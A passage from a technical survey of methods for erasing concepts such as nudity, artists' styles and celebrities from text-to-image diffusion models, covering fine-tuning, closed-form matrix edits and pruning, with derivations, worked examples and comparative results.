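Both methods choose their weights once, before training. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, found that the relevant neurons change at every step, so the initial choice soon goes out of date. Their method, TRuST, keeps updating the selection, choosing the neurons that most affect how well the picture matches the prompt according to CLIP. TRuST needed up to 22 times fewer steps than earlier methods, with almost no change in FID. The CLIP criterion contributed to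 this reduction. When they kept updating the selection but chose neurons by noise prediction, as SalUn does, training took more than five times as many steps and eight times as long.

TRuST can also remove a combination, such as "child drinking beer", while keeping its parts. Kumari and colleagues had already done this for "kids with guns" by using children without guns as the anchor, but they had to add a loss term to protect each part.

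### Training against adversarial prompts

ESD trains on the concept's name, so a different input may still produce the concept. AdvUnlearn, a method by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, searches for such inputs during training. Before each update, it runs a 30-step search for a prefix that makes the current model produce the target concept, then applies the ESD loss to the prompt with that prefix.

Doing this on the U-Net made attacks harder but raised FID from 18.2 to 26.5. In response, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the text encoder instead and added a loss that keeps the model's predictions unchanged for 243 ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of" an everyday object. The final version had an FID of 19.3 and resisted attacks much better than ESD. The added loss was essential, because ESD applied to the text encoder without it gave an FID of 59.1.

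The new text encoder also works in related models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, without further training, which is convenient for a developer who runs several models on a server. If the weights are public, though, users can just as easily put the original encoder back, and the U-Net can still draw the target.

STEREO changes the U-Net. It alternates between searching for adversarial inputs and removing the concept again, then fine-tunes the model in a way meant to preserve other content. Estimates of the damage to other content vary. Lu and colleagues found 52.8 per cent accuracy on unrelated concepts, almost as low as for gradient ascent. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 15.8, not far above the original model's 14.0. Both results can be true, because FID on everyday captions may not reflect the loss of particular objects.

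VisualErase itself does without adversarial prompts and changes $y$ instead. Xiang and colleagues take a picture of the target and edit the concept out, for example by turning a Van Gogh into a realistic scene with the same layout. The noisy image is $z_t = a\,z_{\text{original}} + b\,\epsilon$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the noise level. They choose the $y$ that would lead from there to the edited picture:

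$$y = \frac{z_t - a\,z_{\text{edited}}}{b} = \epsilon + \frac{a}{b}\,(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{edited}})$$

In the second form, $y$ is the true noise plus the difference between the two pictures, so the model learns to remove Van Gogh's brushwork along with the noise. VisualErase trains the model to do this with both the prompt and an empty one, so that the removal doesn't depend on the prompt's words. None of seven attacks brought the style back, and FID rose only to 14.7.

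### Fine-tuning diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are flow-matching models, so they predict a direction, or velocity, instead of noise. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a study of offensive text inside generated pictures, calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of this. That is true of the original code, but the idea behind ESD still applies. A velocity prediction contains the same gradient of $\log P$ as a noise prediction, only rescaled and shifted by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. The derivation therefore works with the velocity $v$ in place of $\epsilon$:

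$$y = v_{\text{blank}} - \eta\,[v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{blank}}]$$

*FlowErase-RL* (2026), which treats removal in flow-matching models as a reward to maximise, includes ESD among its baselines.

Choosing which weights to train is harder because these transformers process text and image together in joint attention layers, with no separate cross-attention for ESD-x to train. The closest equivalent is probably the set of weights that handles the text. But text and image influence each other in every layer, so a developer can't assume that training those weights will affect only prompts that name the target.

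### What fine-tuning costs

The number of steps, the weights and the material vary widely. These are the settings for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Weights trained | Steps | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention, or the rest of the U-Net | 1,000 | The concept's name |
| Concept ablation | Cross-attention keys and values | 100 | 200 prompts and 1,000 generated images |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1,000 | The concept's name and 243 prompts to protect |
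| VisualErase, for styles and celebrities | All attention layers (93.5 million weights) | 1,000 | 1,000 edited pairs for a style, 50 for a celebrity |

Step counts alone exaggerate the difference in training between ESD and concept ablation. ESD processes one image per step for 1,000 steps, while concept ablation processes eight per step for 100 steps, so the totals are 1,000 and 800 images. Concept ablation also needs fewer distinct images than the table indicates, because 200 worked almost as well as 1,000, and 10,000 brought no improvement.

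Searching for adversarial prompts makes fine-tuning much slower. Concept ablation takes three minutes for its 100 steps on two A6000 graphics cards. AdvUnlearn takes 79 seconds per step on one A6000, or almost 22 hours in total, which is roughly 200 times as much computing. A faster version of AdvUnlearn searches for one step instead of 30 and finishes in under three and a half hours, but it is easier to attack and has a slightly worse FID.

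Protecting retained content can also require more training steps. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares methods on requests that arrive one after another. It gives ESD-x only 200 steps per request, at ten times the original learning rate, and concept ablation the usual 100. A version of concept ablation with extra protection for other concepts needs 1,000 steps for a style and 2,000 for other requests. UCE, the closed-form method, handles each request with a single update.

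## Removing a concept by closed-form editing

Closed-form editing solves a least-squares problem to calculate, in one step, new matrices for processing the prompt. Fine-tuning instead adjusts a network's weights in many small steps.

### Why edit the key and value matrices

The text encoder turns each word into a vector, called its embedding. $W_k$ maps this embedding to a key, which helps determine where in the picture the word has an effect, and $W_v$ maps it to a value, which determines what the word adds there. Changing these matrices can therefore change what a word produces without changing the layers that build the picture.

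Keys and values also have the practical advantage of depending only on the prompt, not on the denoising step or the picture so far. A developer can therefore calculate them without generating an image. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) gives this advantage as the reason for editing the matrices that produce them. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers make up 2.2 per cent of the diffusion model's weights.

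Orgad and colleagues' method, TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), was the forerunner of the removal methods. It changes a model's default assumptions. To make roses blue, for example, it gives "roses" in "a pack of roses" the key and value that the word has in "a pack of blue roses". With $c$ for the embedding to edit and $v$ for its new output, TIME minimises

$$\sum \|Wc - v\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

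The second term penalises any change to the matrix. The calculation takes about 0.4 seconds.

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 such edits, including one that makes dogs green. The edit worked in 88 per cent of images for the edited prompt and 69 per cent for related prompts such as "a puppy". But for prompts it should not have affected, such as "a cat", the share of correct images fell from 90 to 68 per cent. A larger $\lambda$ reduces these unwanted changes but also makes the edit less likely to carry over to related prompts, because the penalty treats changes in every direction alike.

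### Calculating the new matrix

UCE lets the developer say what to protect. Each target embedding $c$ gets a new output $v$, normally the anchor's old output, and each protected embedding $p$ should keep its old output $W_{\text{old}}\,p$. The new matrix minimises the total squared error:

$$\min_W \sum_{c} \|Wc - v\|^2 + \sum_{p} \|Wp - W_{\text{old}}\,p\|^2$$

This function has no false minima, so it is enough to find where its derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

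$$2\sum_c (Wc - v)\,c^\top + 2\sum_p (Wp - W_{\text{old}}\,p)\,p^\top = 0$$

Moving the terms without $W$ to the right gives

$$W\left(\sum_c cc^\top + \sum_p pp^\top\right) = \sum_c vc^\top + \sum_p W_{\text{old}}\,pp^\top$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the UCE update:

$$W = \left(\sum_c vc^\top + \sum_p W_{\text{old}}\,pp^\top\right)\left(\sum_c cc^\top + \sum_p pp^\top\right)^{-1}$$

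UCE applies this formula separately to every $W_k$ and $W_v$. When a name consists of several word fragments, UCE matches the last one to the last fragment of the anchor.

The inverse exists only if the list contains as many linearly independent embeddings as an embedding has dimensions, which is 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to the second bracket and $\lambda W_{\text{old}}$ to the first. With no protected list, the result equals TIME's solution.

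UCE removed each of the ten kinds of object from the ESD tests well, even without a protected list. A classifier still recognised the removed object in 2.6 per cent of images, compared with 12.6 per cent for ESD. It recognised the other nine in 79.8 per cent of images, slightly more than the 78.2 per cent for the original model. UCE removed nudity less well. Gandikota and colleagues measured a reduction of 49 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for ESD-u.

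### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so every embedding is its own output. The target is $(1, 0)$, its new output is $(0, 1)$, and the protected embedding is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends the target to $(0, 1)$ and leaves the protected embedding at $(0.6, 0.8)$, so it meets both requirements exactly. But it also changes the output of a word on neither list. In this example that word is the anchor, $(0, 1)$, whose output the target has taken over. The anchor now maps to $(0.75, 0.25)$, which includes three quarters of the target's old output.

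The effect is stronger when the protected embedding is closer to the target. If the protected embedding is $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead, the edit again meets both requirements, but $(0, 1)$ maps to $(1.33, -0.33)$. The matrix has to map two similar embeddings very differently, and the steep change between them also affects embeddings further away.

Protecting $(0, 1)$ as well doesn't solve the problem, because two dimensions cannot satisfy three requirements. The table compares the possible edits:

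| Edit | Target (1, 0) | Related concept (0.6, 0.8) | Anchor (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| TIME, λ = 0.1 | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 1.35) | (0, 1) |
| UCE, protecting the related concept | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| The same with λ = 0.1 | (0.13, 0.87) | (0.53, 0.87) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| UCE, protecting both | (0.18, 0.82) | (0.30, 1.10) | (0.24, 0.76) |

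TIME damages the related concept, and protecting that concept moves the damage to the anchor. The identity term spreads the damage more evenly but makes both the removal and the protection inexact.

With 768 dimensions there is far more room, but the edit can still change content that isn't listed. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten artists and checked 100 others who were listed for neither removal nor protection. Those 100 stayed nearly unchanged only if the edit protected at least 500 further artists.

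### Embeddings that still produce the target

UCE gives the target's name a new output, but another embedding may still produce the old one. In the example, $(-0.33, 1.33)$ now maps to $(1, 0)$, the target's original output. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, find such an embedding $c'$ in the real model by solving a second least-squares problem across all the key and value matrices:

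$$\min_{c'}\; \lambda\,\|c'\|^2 + \sum_{W} \|W_{\text{old}}\,c - W_{\text{new}}\,c'\|^2$$

After UCE had removed nudity, the word "nudity" produced landscapes, but the embedding $c'$ produced nudity again. RECE removes $c'$ with the UCE formula, calculates a new $c'$ for the edited model and repeats. The $\lambda$ term keeps $c'$ small, because removing a large $c'$ badly damaged unrelated pictures. In a five-round trial, the first three embeddings still produced nudity and the last two did not, so RECE uses three rounds for nudity. It uses one round for an artist's style.

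With its extra rounds, RECE removes more nudity than UCE. On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The FID between the edited and original models' images rose from 1.82 with UCE to 2.82 with RECE, which is still small. But adversarial prompts that exploit access to the weights still succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, so three rounds do not block every prompt that can recover the concept.

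RECE also depends on what the model associates with the target word. When Gong and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "nudity" 60 times, the detector found 89 exposed female body parts and one exposed male body part. On the I2P prompts, RECE cut the number of exposed female body parts from 204 to 8, but the number of male ones only from 56 to 10. A developer could probably reduce this gap by adding terms for male nudity to the target list.

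### Traces of the target in other words

The text encoder mixes information between words, so the embeddings of the surrounding words also carry part of the target concept, and an edit to its name alone misses that part. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

MACE (mass concept erasure) starts with a closed-form edit that changes the keys and values of the words around the target concept's name. If the target is "airplane" and the replacement is "sky", the other words in the prompt get the keys and values they would have if "sky" replaced "airplane". The word "airplane" keeps its keys and values at this stage.

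MACE then trains a small LoRA for each target, in 50 steps. It generates eight pictures of the target, uses a segmentation program to find the target in them, and trains the LoRA to reduce attention from those areas to the target's name. Most of this training uses the later, less noisy denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait is a vague outline that could become almost anyone, so changing those steps to remove Bill Clinton could also damage the model's pictures of Bill Murray.

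A final least-squares calculation merges the LoRAs. It looks for one matrix that gives each target the output its own LoRA would give, while protected text keeps its original output. This step matters when there are many targets. Lu, Wang and colleagues removed 100 celebrities and checked how often a face detector recognised them and 100 others:

| Version of MACE | Removed celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
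|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Edit of surrounding words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With LoRAs, averaged together | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With LoRAs, merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, trained mainly on later denoising steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

MACE's closed-form edit contributes little to the removal. The method's success with many concepts depends on its trained adapters, which also account for most of its computation.

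### Keeping protected concepts fixed

UCE adds the errors on targets and protected concepts together, so its edit can damage a protected concept if this improves the removal enough. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by writing the new matrix as $W_{\text{old}} + \Delta$ and allowing only changes with $\Delta p = 0$ for every protected embedding $p$. In the two-dimensional example, $\Delta$ must map $(0.6, 0.8)$ to zero, so it can act only on the part of an embedding that lies along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. The target $(1, 0)$ has a component in that direction, so the edit can still change its output.

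Li and colleagues also offer a proof that UCE, with its identity term, always disturbs the protected concepts, but they overlook embeddings that are perpendicular to every target. If the protected embedding in the example were $(0, 1)$, UCE would leave it unchanged for any $\lambda$. Embeddings of real concepts are rarely perpendicular, though, so the criticism is fair in practice.

In SPEED, each independent protected embedding uses up one of the 768 dimensions, so protecting all 1,734 artists listed in Li and colleagues' tests could leave no room for an edit. SPEED therefore first estimates how far the removal would shift each protected concept and drops those that would shift less than average. It then adds slight variations of the remaining concepts to cover more of their neighbourhood. It also keeps the outputs for the empty prompt and for the marker that begins every prompt unchanged,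 because every picture depends on them.

These steps helped preserve other artists' styles when the target was Van Gogh. The FID between pictures in four of those styles before and after the edit was 48.2 without the filter, 38.0 with it, and 29.4 with the variations as well. The protection is still approximate because SPEED drops some concepts from the list and treats directions that the rest hardly use as free to change.

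TIME, UCE, RECE and MACE change both keys and values, whereas SPEED changes only the values, on the grounds that keys mostly control layout. Lu, Wang and colleagues found that training MACE's LoRAs for the values alone worked less well than training them for both. SPEED's results suggest that this finding is specific to MACE's training.

### Deleting directions

*CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) deletes the target's directions from the weights instead of giving the target a new output. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the procedure as spectral. CURE splits the embeddings of prompts about the target into their main directions, weights these by strength, and projects them out of the cross-attention matrices.

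In the two-dimensional example, a full projection would send the target $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and the related concept $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 0.8)$, removing everything the related concept shared with the target. CURE reduces this damage by calculating a second projection from the retained concepts and keeping what the two projections have in common. But if a target and a retained concept share nearly everything, very little is left to delete.

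More recent methods vary these ideas. Like SPEED, *HOSE* (2026) restricts changes to directions perpendicular to the protected concepts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) rotates the weight vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats a UCE-style edit until many entries of the matrix are zero, which makes the method similar to pruning.

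### Run times and numbers of concepts

Closed-form edits are hundreds or thousands of times faster than fine-tuning. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, Gong and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds for UCE, 3.4 seconds for RECE, 23 minutes for concept ablation and 62 minutes for ESD. The edited model also generates images as fast as before, because its matrices are the same size.

The number of targets has little effect on UCE's speed but a large effect on its quality. Li and colleagues removed 10 and then 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and protected another 100. The original model's pictures of the protected celebrities were recognisable 89.7 per cent of the time.

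| Method | Time for 10 | Time for 100 | Removed faces recognised (100 removed) | Protected faces recognised (10 removed) | Protected faces recognised (100 removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 15 min | 150 min | 42.9% | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| UCE | 1.5 s | 2.1 s | 0.0% | 71.2% | 20.9% |
| RECE | 2.5 s | 11.0 s | 2.4% | 67.4% | 23.7% |
| MACE | 3.5 min | 29 min | 4.8% | 87.7% | 80.2% |
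| SPEED | 3.8 s | 5.0 s | 5.9% | 89.1% | 85.5% |

UCE's score of zero for the removed faces does not count as a success, because the edited model could barely draw anything. After 100 removals, its pictures for ordinary captions hardly matched the text, with a CLIP similarity of 13.5 compared with 26.5 for the original model.

Gandikota and colleagues reported a much better result for UCE. When they removed 100 artists, FID on COCO rose only from 14.5 to 15.1, though it reached 72.4 when they removed 500. In the MACE tests by Lu, Wang and colleagues, UCE had an FID of 77.7 after removing just 100 artists. The protected lists probably explain much of the difference. Gandikota and colleagues protected 900 artists while removing 100, whereas the MACE tests had only 100 artists to retain. It is therefore safer to protect far more concepts than are removed when using UCE for many targets.

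MACE is a poor choice for removing a single concept. When Li and colleagues removed Snoopy, pictures of Hello Kitty changed much more with MACE (an FID of 75.4) than with UCE (27.9) or SPEED (21.7). For large numbers of edits, Kim and Qi mention EMCID, which combines a training stage with closed-form updates and can make over 1,000 changes at once.

### What the edit leaves intact

All these methods change how the network processes words. The self-attention and feed-forward layers, which help generate the image, keep their original weights and can still produce the target concept in response to something other than its name.

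*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that prompts which evoke a concept without naming it consistently get past existing closed-form edits. These edits represent the concept by a few short prompts containing its name. The paper proposes representing it by the activations inside cross-attention instead, which are closer to the image the network will generate. This should catch more paraphrases, but it still edits only how the prompt influences the image.

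With public weights, a user can undo a UCE edit completely by copying the original key and value matrices back from an unedited model, without needing a paraphrase. Restoring the original text encoder undoes AdvUnlearn in the same way. Closed-form editing therefore suits a hosted service better than a public release, unless the developer has never published the original weights.

### Models without separate cross-attention layers

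The UCE formula needs a matrix that takes only text embeddings as input. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE can work in any architecture whose cross-attention uses such matrices. The paper rules out MACE for autoregressive models, which generate a picture piece by piece, because MACE's training depends on the denoising steps of a diffusion model.

Stable Diffusion 3 has only joint attention layers, so after the first layer the vector for "Snoopy" also depends on the image and the denoising step. The formula therefore no longer has a single fixed $c$. In single-stream transformers, the same matrices process both text and image, so an edit aimed at a word can also change how the model handles the image.

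Li and colleagues adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3 and show example pictures in which the target concept is gone and other content remains. These examples are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than the tests on version 1.4. Another option is to edit the text encoder, since it comes before the joint layers. Kim and Qi describe ReFACT, which does this for CLIP, but Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, and a concept removed from one could still influence the image through another.

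Researchers have also begun to design methods specifically for these architectures. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) cites two such methods from 2026: Z-Erase, for single-stream transformers, and differential vector erasure, which works on flow-matching models without training.

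## Removing a concept by pruning

Pruning can remove a concept by zeroing the weights that matter most to it. The formula for scoring these weights can be the same one used to shrink a network by zeroing its least important weights. Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, scores each weight by its size and the strength of its input, then zeroes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of a weight matrix. ConceptPrune calculates the same score from prompts about the target concept, but zeroes weights near the top of the ranking.

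Shrinking a model does not by itself remove concepts. Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*, pruned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to cut its computation by 20 per cent, then fine-tuned it on everyday photographs. The smaller model could still imitate Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. Its pictures matched prompts naming these artists almost as well as the original model's did (a CLIP similarity of 34.3, compared with 34.4).

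### How ConceptPrune scores the weights

ConceptPrune works on the second weight matrix, $W$, of each feed-forward layer. The entry $W_{ij}$ connects hidden neuron $j$, whose value is one of the layer's activations, to output $i$. Chavhan and colleagues also call these single connections "neurons", which is confusing because their method never removes a whole neuron.

The developer writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept. For nudity, one prompt is for a photo of a naked person and the other is for a photo of a person. For an object such as a parachute, one prompt is for a parachute in a garden and the other is for just a garden. The model generates both pictures in a pair from the same random noise, so any difference in its activations comes from the wording.

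While the model generates the pictures, the program records how strongly each neuron fires. It squares the neuron's activations, adds them up over all the target prompts and image positions, and takes the square root. The result is the norm $\|h_j\|$, and the score of a weight is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|h_j\|$$

Each weight also has a reference score, computed from the plain prompts. ConceptPrune zeroes a weight if its target score is in the top $k$ per cent of its row and higher than its reference score.

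Each row of weights produces one number in the layer's output, so ranking the weights row by row limits how many any output can lose at one denoising step. Rows in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have between 1,280 and 5,120 weights, so with $k = 2$, an output can lose about 26 weights in the narrowest layers and about 102 in the widest.

### A worked example

Take a row with only three weights, and let the method consider the top two:

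| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Norm for the target prompts | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Norm for the plain prompts | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Target score | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reference score | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Result | Kept | Set to zero | Kept |

The first weight has the highest target score, but its reference score, computed on the plain prompts, is even higher, so ConceptPrune keeps it. The second weight's target score is also in the top two and is four times its reference score, so ConceptPrune removes it. The third weight's target score is not in the top two, so ConceptPrune keeps it.

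If we treat the norms as the activations at one image position, the row's output before pruning is $1.0 - 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5$ for the target prompt and $1.25 - 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.35$ for the plain one. Pruning raises these to 1.3 and 1.55. The gap between the prompts shrinks from 0.85 to 0.25, so the words "in the style of Van Gogh" make much less difference. But pruning also changes the output for the plain prompt by 0.2, because the second neuron was slightly active there too.

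The weight's size appears in both scores, so it cancels out when ConceptPrune compares them. The result depends only on whether the neuron fires more strongly for the target prompts, and size matters only for the ranking within a row. ConceptPrune also doesn't require a minimum difference between the scores. If the first neuron's norm for the plain prompts were 1.9 instead of 2.5, its reference score would be 0.95 and ConceptPrune would cut the largest weight in the row, even though the neuron fires almost as strongly without Van Gogh in the prompt.

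This makes the method vulnerable to an objection in *Concept Acupuncturist*, that one neuron may encode several concepts. A neuron that responds to Van Gogh, for example, may also respond to thick paint in general. The paper therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into more numerous and more specific features, so that a developer can target a feature instead of a neuron.

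Chavhan and colleagues reversed their comparison to check that it separates the style from the rest of the picture. This time they removed the high-ranking weights that scored higher for the *plain* prompts. In their example pictures, the object disappeared and Van Gogh's style remained.

### Combining the denoising steps

A neuron may respond to the target at one denoising step and not at the next, so ConceptPrune selects weights separately at each step. It then sets to zero every weight that it selected at any of roughly the first ten of the 50 steps. These weights stay at zero for the whole generation.

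Chavhan and colleagues found that the first ten denoising steps were usually enough, and suggest that the model forms styles and objects early and adds detail later. This might work less well for faces, which MACE removes mainly at the later steps. ConceptPrune's tests did not include removing a particular person.

A weight needs to qualify at only one step, so a brief response can be enough to remove it. *Forget-It-All* (2026), a later method for removing several concepts, combines the scores from all steps before choosing which weights to prune. This favours weights that are strongly and consistently relevant. The method then ranks the weights within each channel and across the whole layer, so that the pruned weights are not all in the same few channels.

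To remove several objects with ConceptPrune, the developer makes a mask for each object and removes everything that any of the masks selects. In Chavhan and colleagues' test, a classifier still recognised the removed objects in 7 per cent of images after ConceptPrune and 4 per cent after UCE. They warn that combining masks for very many objects could reduce image quality.

The selected weights make up less than 3 per cent of the second feed-forward matrices and about 0.12 per cent of the whole model, or roughly a million of the U-Net's approximately 860 million weights. But Chavhan and colleagues define this share for the mask at a single step, so the combined mask could be larger.

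### What "training-free" covers

ConceptPrune is training-free in that it uses no loss, gradients or training images, but it does need prompts and some computation. To remove the concept of a parachute, Chavhan and colleagues used 12 scenes, which meant generating 24 pictures. They ran all 50 denoising steps for each picture, although the method uses activations from only the first ten or so.

The label also leaves out the search for good settings. Chavhan and colleagues used the top 2 per cent and ten steps for styles and objects, the top 1 per cent and nine steps for nudity, and the top 5 per cent and 20 steps to make the model draw women instead of men, or the reverse. Presumably they had to try several values and look at the pictures, and a new kind of concept would require another search.

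The gender test used the prompts for one gender as the reference for the other. The pruned model reversed the gender in 87 per cent of cases on average across 35 professions. Some of the failures, for example with carpenters and secretaries, were pictures with no person in them.

Two of the best-known methods that use masks, P-ESD and *Sculpting Memory*, rely on gradient descent, although Zhang, Ding and colleagues describe pruning-based removal in general as training-free.

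### Learning the mask

P-ESD, by Yang and colleagues, finds the weights to remove by training. It uses the ESD loss but leaves the weights themselves fixed. Each weight gets a trainable number $m$, and the network multiplies the weight by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10m}}$$

This is a sigmoid function, so its value is always between 0 and 1. Training starts with $m = 1$ for every weight, which makes each multiplier 0.99995 and leaves the model almost unchanged. Over 250 steps, gradient descent lowers $m$ wherever weakening a weight reduces the loss. At the end, P-ESD sets every multiplier above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. Since $m = 0$ gives a multiplier of exactly 0.5, this removes every weight whose $m$ has fallen to 0 or below.

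The factor of 10 makes the curve steep, so most multipliers end up close to 0 or 1 and rounding them changes little. A factor of 5 removed the concept less effectively, while a factor of 15 raised the FID from 13.60 to 14.06.

ESD's fine-tuning can change a weight of 0.50 to 0.53 or −0.10, whereas P-ESD's mask can only keep the weight or remove it, but this is enough to erase a concept. Yang and colleagues report that P-ESD removes about 0.0012 per cent of the weights, or around 10,000 if the percentage refers to the whole U-Net, which is roughly a hundredth of ConceptPrune's total. One likely reason is that ConceptPrune scores each weight separately and fills a quota in every row, whereas P-ESD trains all the multipliers together and removes a weight only if doing so lowers the objective.

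Yang and colleagues followed ESD's choice of layers for each kind of target. For a style, most of the removed weights were in the cross-attention value matrices, the only matrices edited by SPEED, a closed-form method. For the tench, a fish, most were in attention projections and feed-forward layers. ConceptPrune searches only the feed-forward layers, so it may be missing useful weights elsewhere.

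Ordinary pruning removes the smallest weights regardless of the concept. Pruning the smallest 10 per cent of weights before or after ESD training removed nudity more effectively than ESD alone. P-ESD was more effective still, and it removed far fewer weights.

### Removing weights or whole neurons

As a comparison with their own method, Yang and colleagues tested switching off the neurons that respond to nudity. They first removed nudity with ESD and found the neuron whose activation had fallen most in each layer they examined. They then set those neurons to zero. The layers were convolutional, so each neuron was a whole map covering the picture.

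| Method | Nudity removed on ordinary prompts | FID on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| ESD with whole neurons removed | 87% | 17.31 |
| P-ESD, which removes single weights | 95% | 13.60 |

ESD alone had an FID of 14.32, so removing the neurons clearly worsened image quality. P-ESD scored slightly better than ESD.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to concepts sharing neurons. Some neurons control general properties, such as colour or material, that matter for nudity and many other concepts. In the matrix from the worked example, each neuron has a column of weights, one for each output. Removing the neuron zeroes the whole column, including connections that help draw brick or sand. Removing a single weight zeroes only one entry, so the neuron can still influence every other output.

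The comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations for the difference. The neuron version selected neurons by their activations, while P-ESD selected weights by training. The neuron version also started from a model that ESD had already changed. A fairer test would train masks for weights and for neurons with the same loss.

### Results on ordinary prompts

In Chavhan and colleagues' test on the I2P prompts, ConceptPrune reduced nudity by 94.1 per cent, ESD by 88 per cent and UCE by 85.6 per cent. ConceptPrune's lead is uncertain because Zhang, Ding and colleagues measured a smaller reduction for it.

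In its own paper, ConceptPrune also removed objects well. A classifier still recognised the removed object in 1.8 per cent of images on average, compared with 2.7 per cent for UCE and 12.5 per cent for ESD. About half of the difference from ESD came from churches, the object ESD removed least successfully. After ConceptPrune, the classifier recognised churches in only 1.9 per cent of images. But *ActErase* (2026) repeated the object test with the same set-up and found that ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune all had limited success. *ActErase* proposes a competing method, so neither set of results is independent.

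To test the removal of artists' styles, Chavhan and colleagues used 50 painting titles as prompts for each of five artists. They counted a removal as successful if the edited model's picture matched the prompt less well than the original model's. ConceptPrune succeeded for 94 per cent of pictures, concept ablation for 65 per cent and ESD for 49 per cent. ConceptPrune's lowest rate for any artist was 84 per cent, for Van Gogh. The measure is generous, since even a slightly worse match counts as a success.

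Yang and colleagues' results are better evidence about pruning itself, because they use the same loss for fine-tuning and for pruning. They also made a pruning version of concept ablation, called P-AC. The table gives the share of ordinary test prompts for which the target no longer appeared:

| Target | ESD | P-ESD | Concept ablation | P-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 80% | 95% | 63% | 83% |
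| Van Gogh's style | 84% | 100% | 82% | 80% |
| Church | 86% | 88% | – | – |
| Parachute | 94% | 96% | – | – |
| Garbage truck | 98% | 100% | – | – |
| Tench | 100% | 100% | – | – |

Pruning removed nudity much more effectively than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning already removed objects well, so pruning could improve little there, and for Van Gogh's style pruning helped with only one of the two losses. On the full set of I2P prompts, the detector found 122 exposed body parts after ESD and 19 after P-ESD, compared with 227 after concept ablation and 140 after P-AC. The choice of loss therefore still matters a great deal with pruning.

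The main reason Yang and colleagues give for pruning is resistance to adversarial prompts, which can reactivate neurons that fine-tuning has only quietened.

### Neuron masks in diffusion transformers

Training a multiplier for every weight takes a lot of computation in a large model. FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion transformer from Black Forest Labs, has 12 billion weights. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore trained a mask over its neurons, which are far fewer, in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025).

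They also changed the loss. ESD and P-ESD compare predictions at single denoising steps, whereas Zhang, Jin and colleagues compare finished pictures. Let $F(x, c)$ be the picture that the original model makes from starting noise $x$ and prompt $c$, and let $F_M$ be the same for the masked model. The loss is

$$\|F_M(x, c_{\text{target}}) - F(x, c_{\text{blank}})\|^2 + \beta\,\|F_M(x, c_{\text{other}}) - F(x, c_{\text{other}})\|^2$$

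The first term makes the target prompt produce what an empty prompt would have produced from the same noise. The second keeps pictures for other prompts as they were, and a larger $\beta$ protects them more. The program works backwards through the whole generation to calculate the gradient. It saves only the result of each step and recalculates the rest, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

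Training took 400 steps on one H100 graphics card, with 20 prompts about the target. Detectors then looked for the removed content in pictures made from new prompts:

| Target | Original FLUX | ESD | Concept ablation | Neuron mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 64% | 22% | 42% | 4% |
| Guns, knives and drugs | 100% | 78% | 90% | 43% |
| Characters such as Batman | 100% | 81% | 11% | 10% |
| Art styles | 37% | 4% | 8% | 1% |

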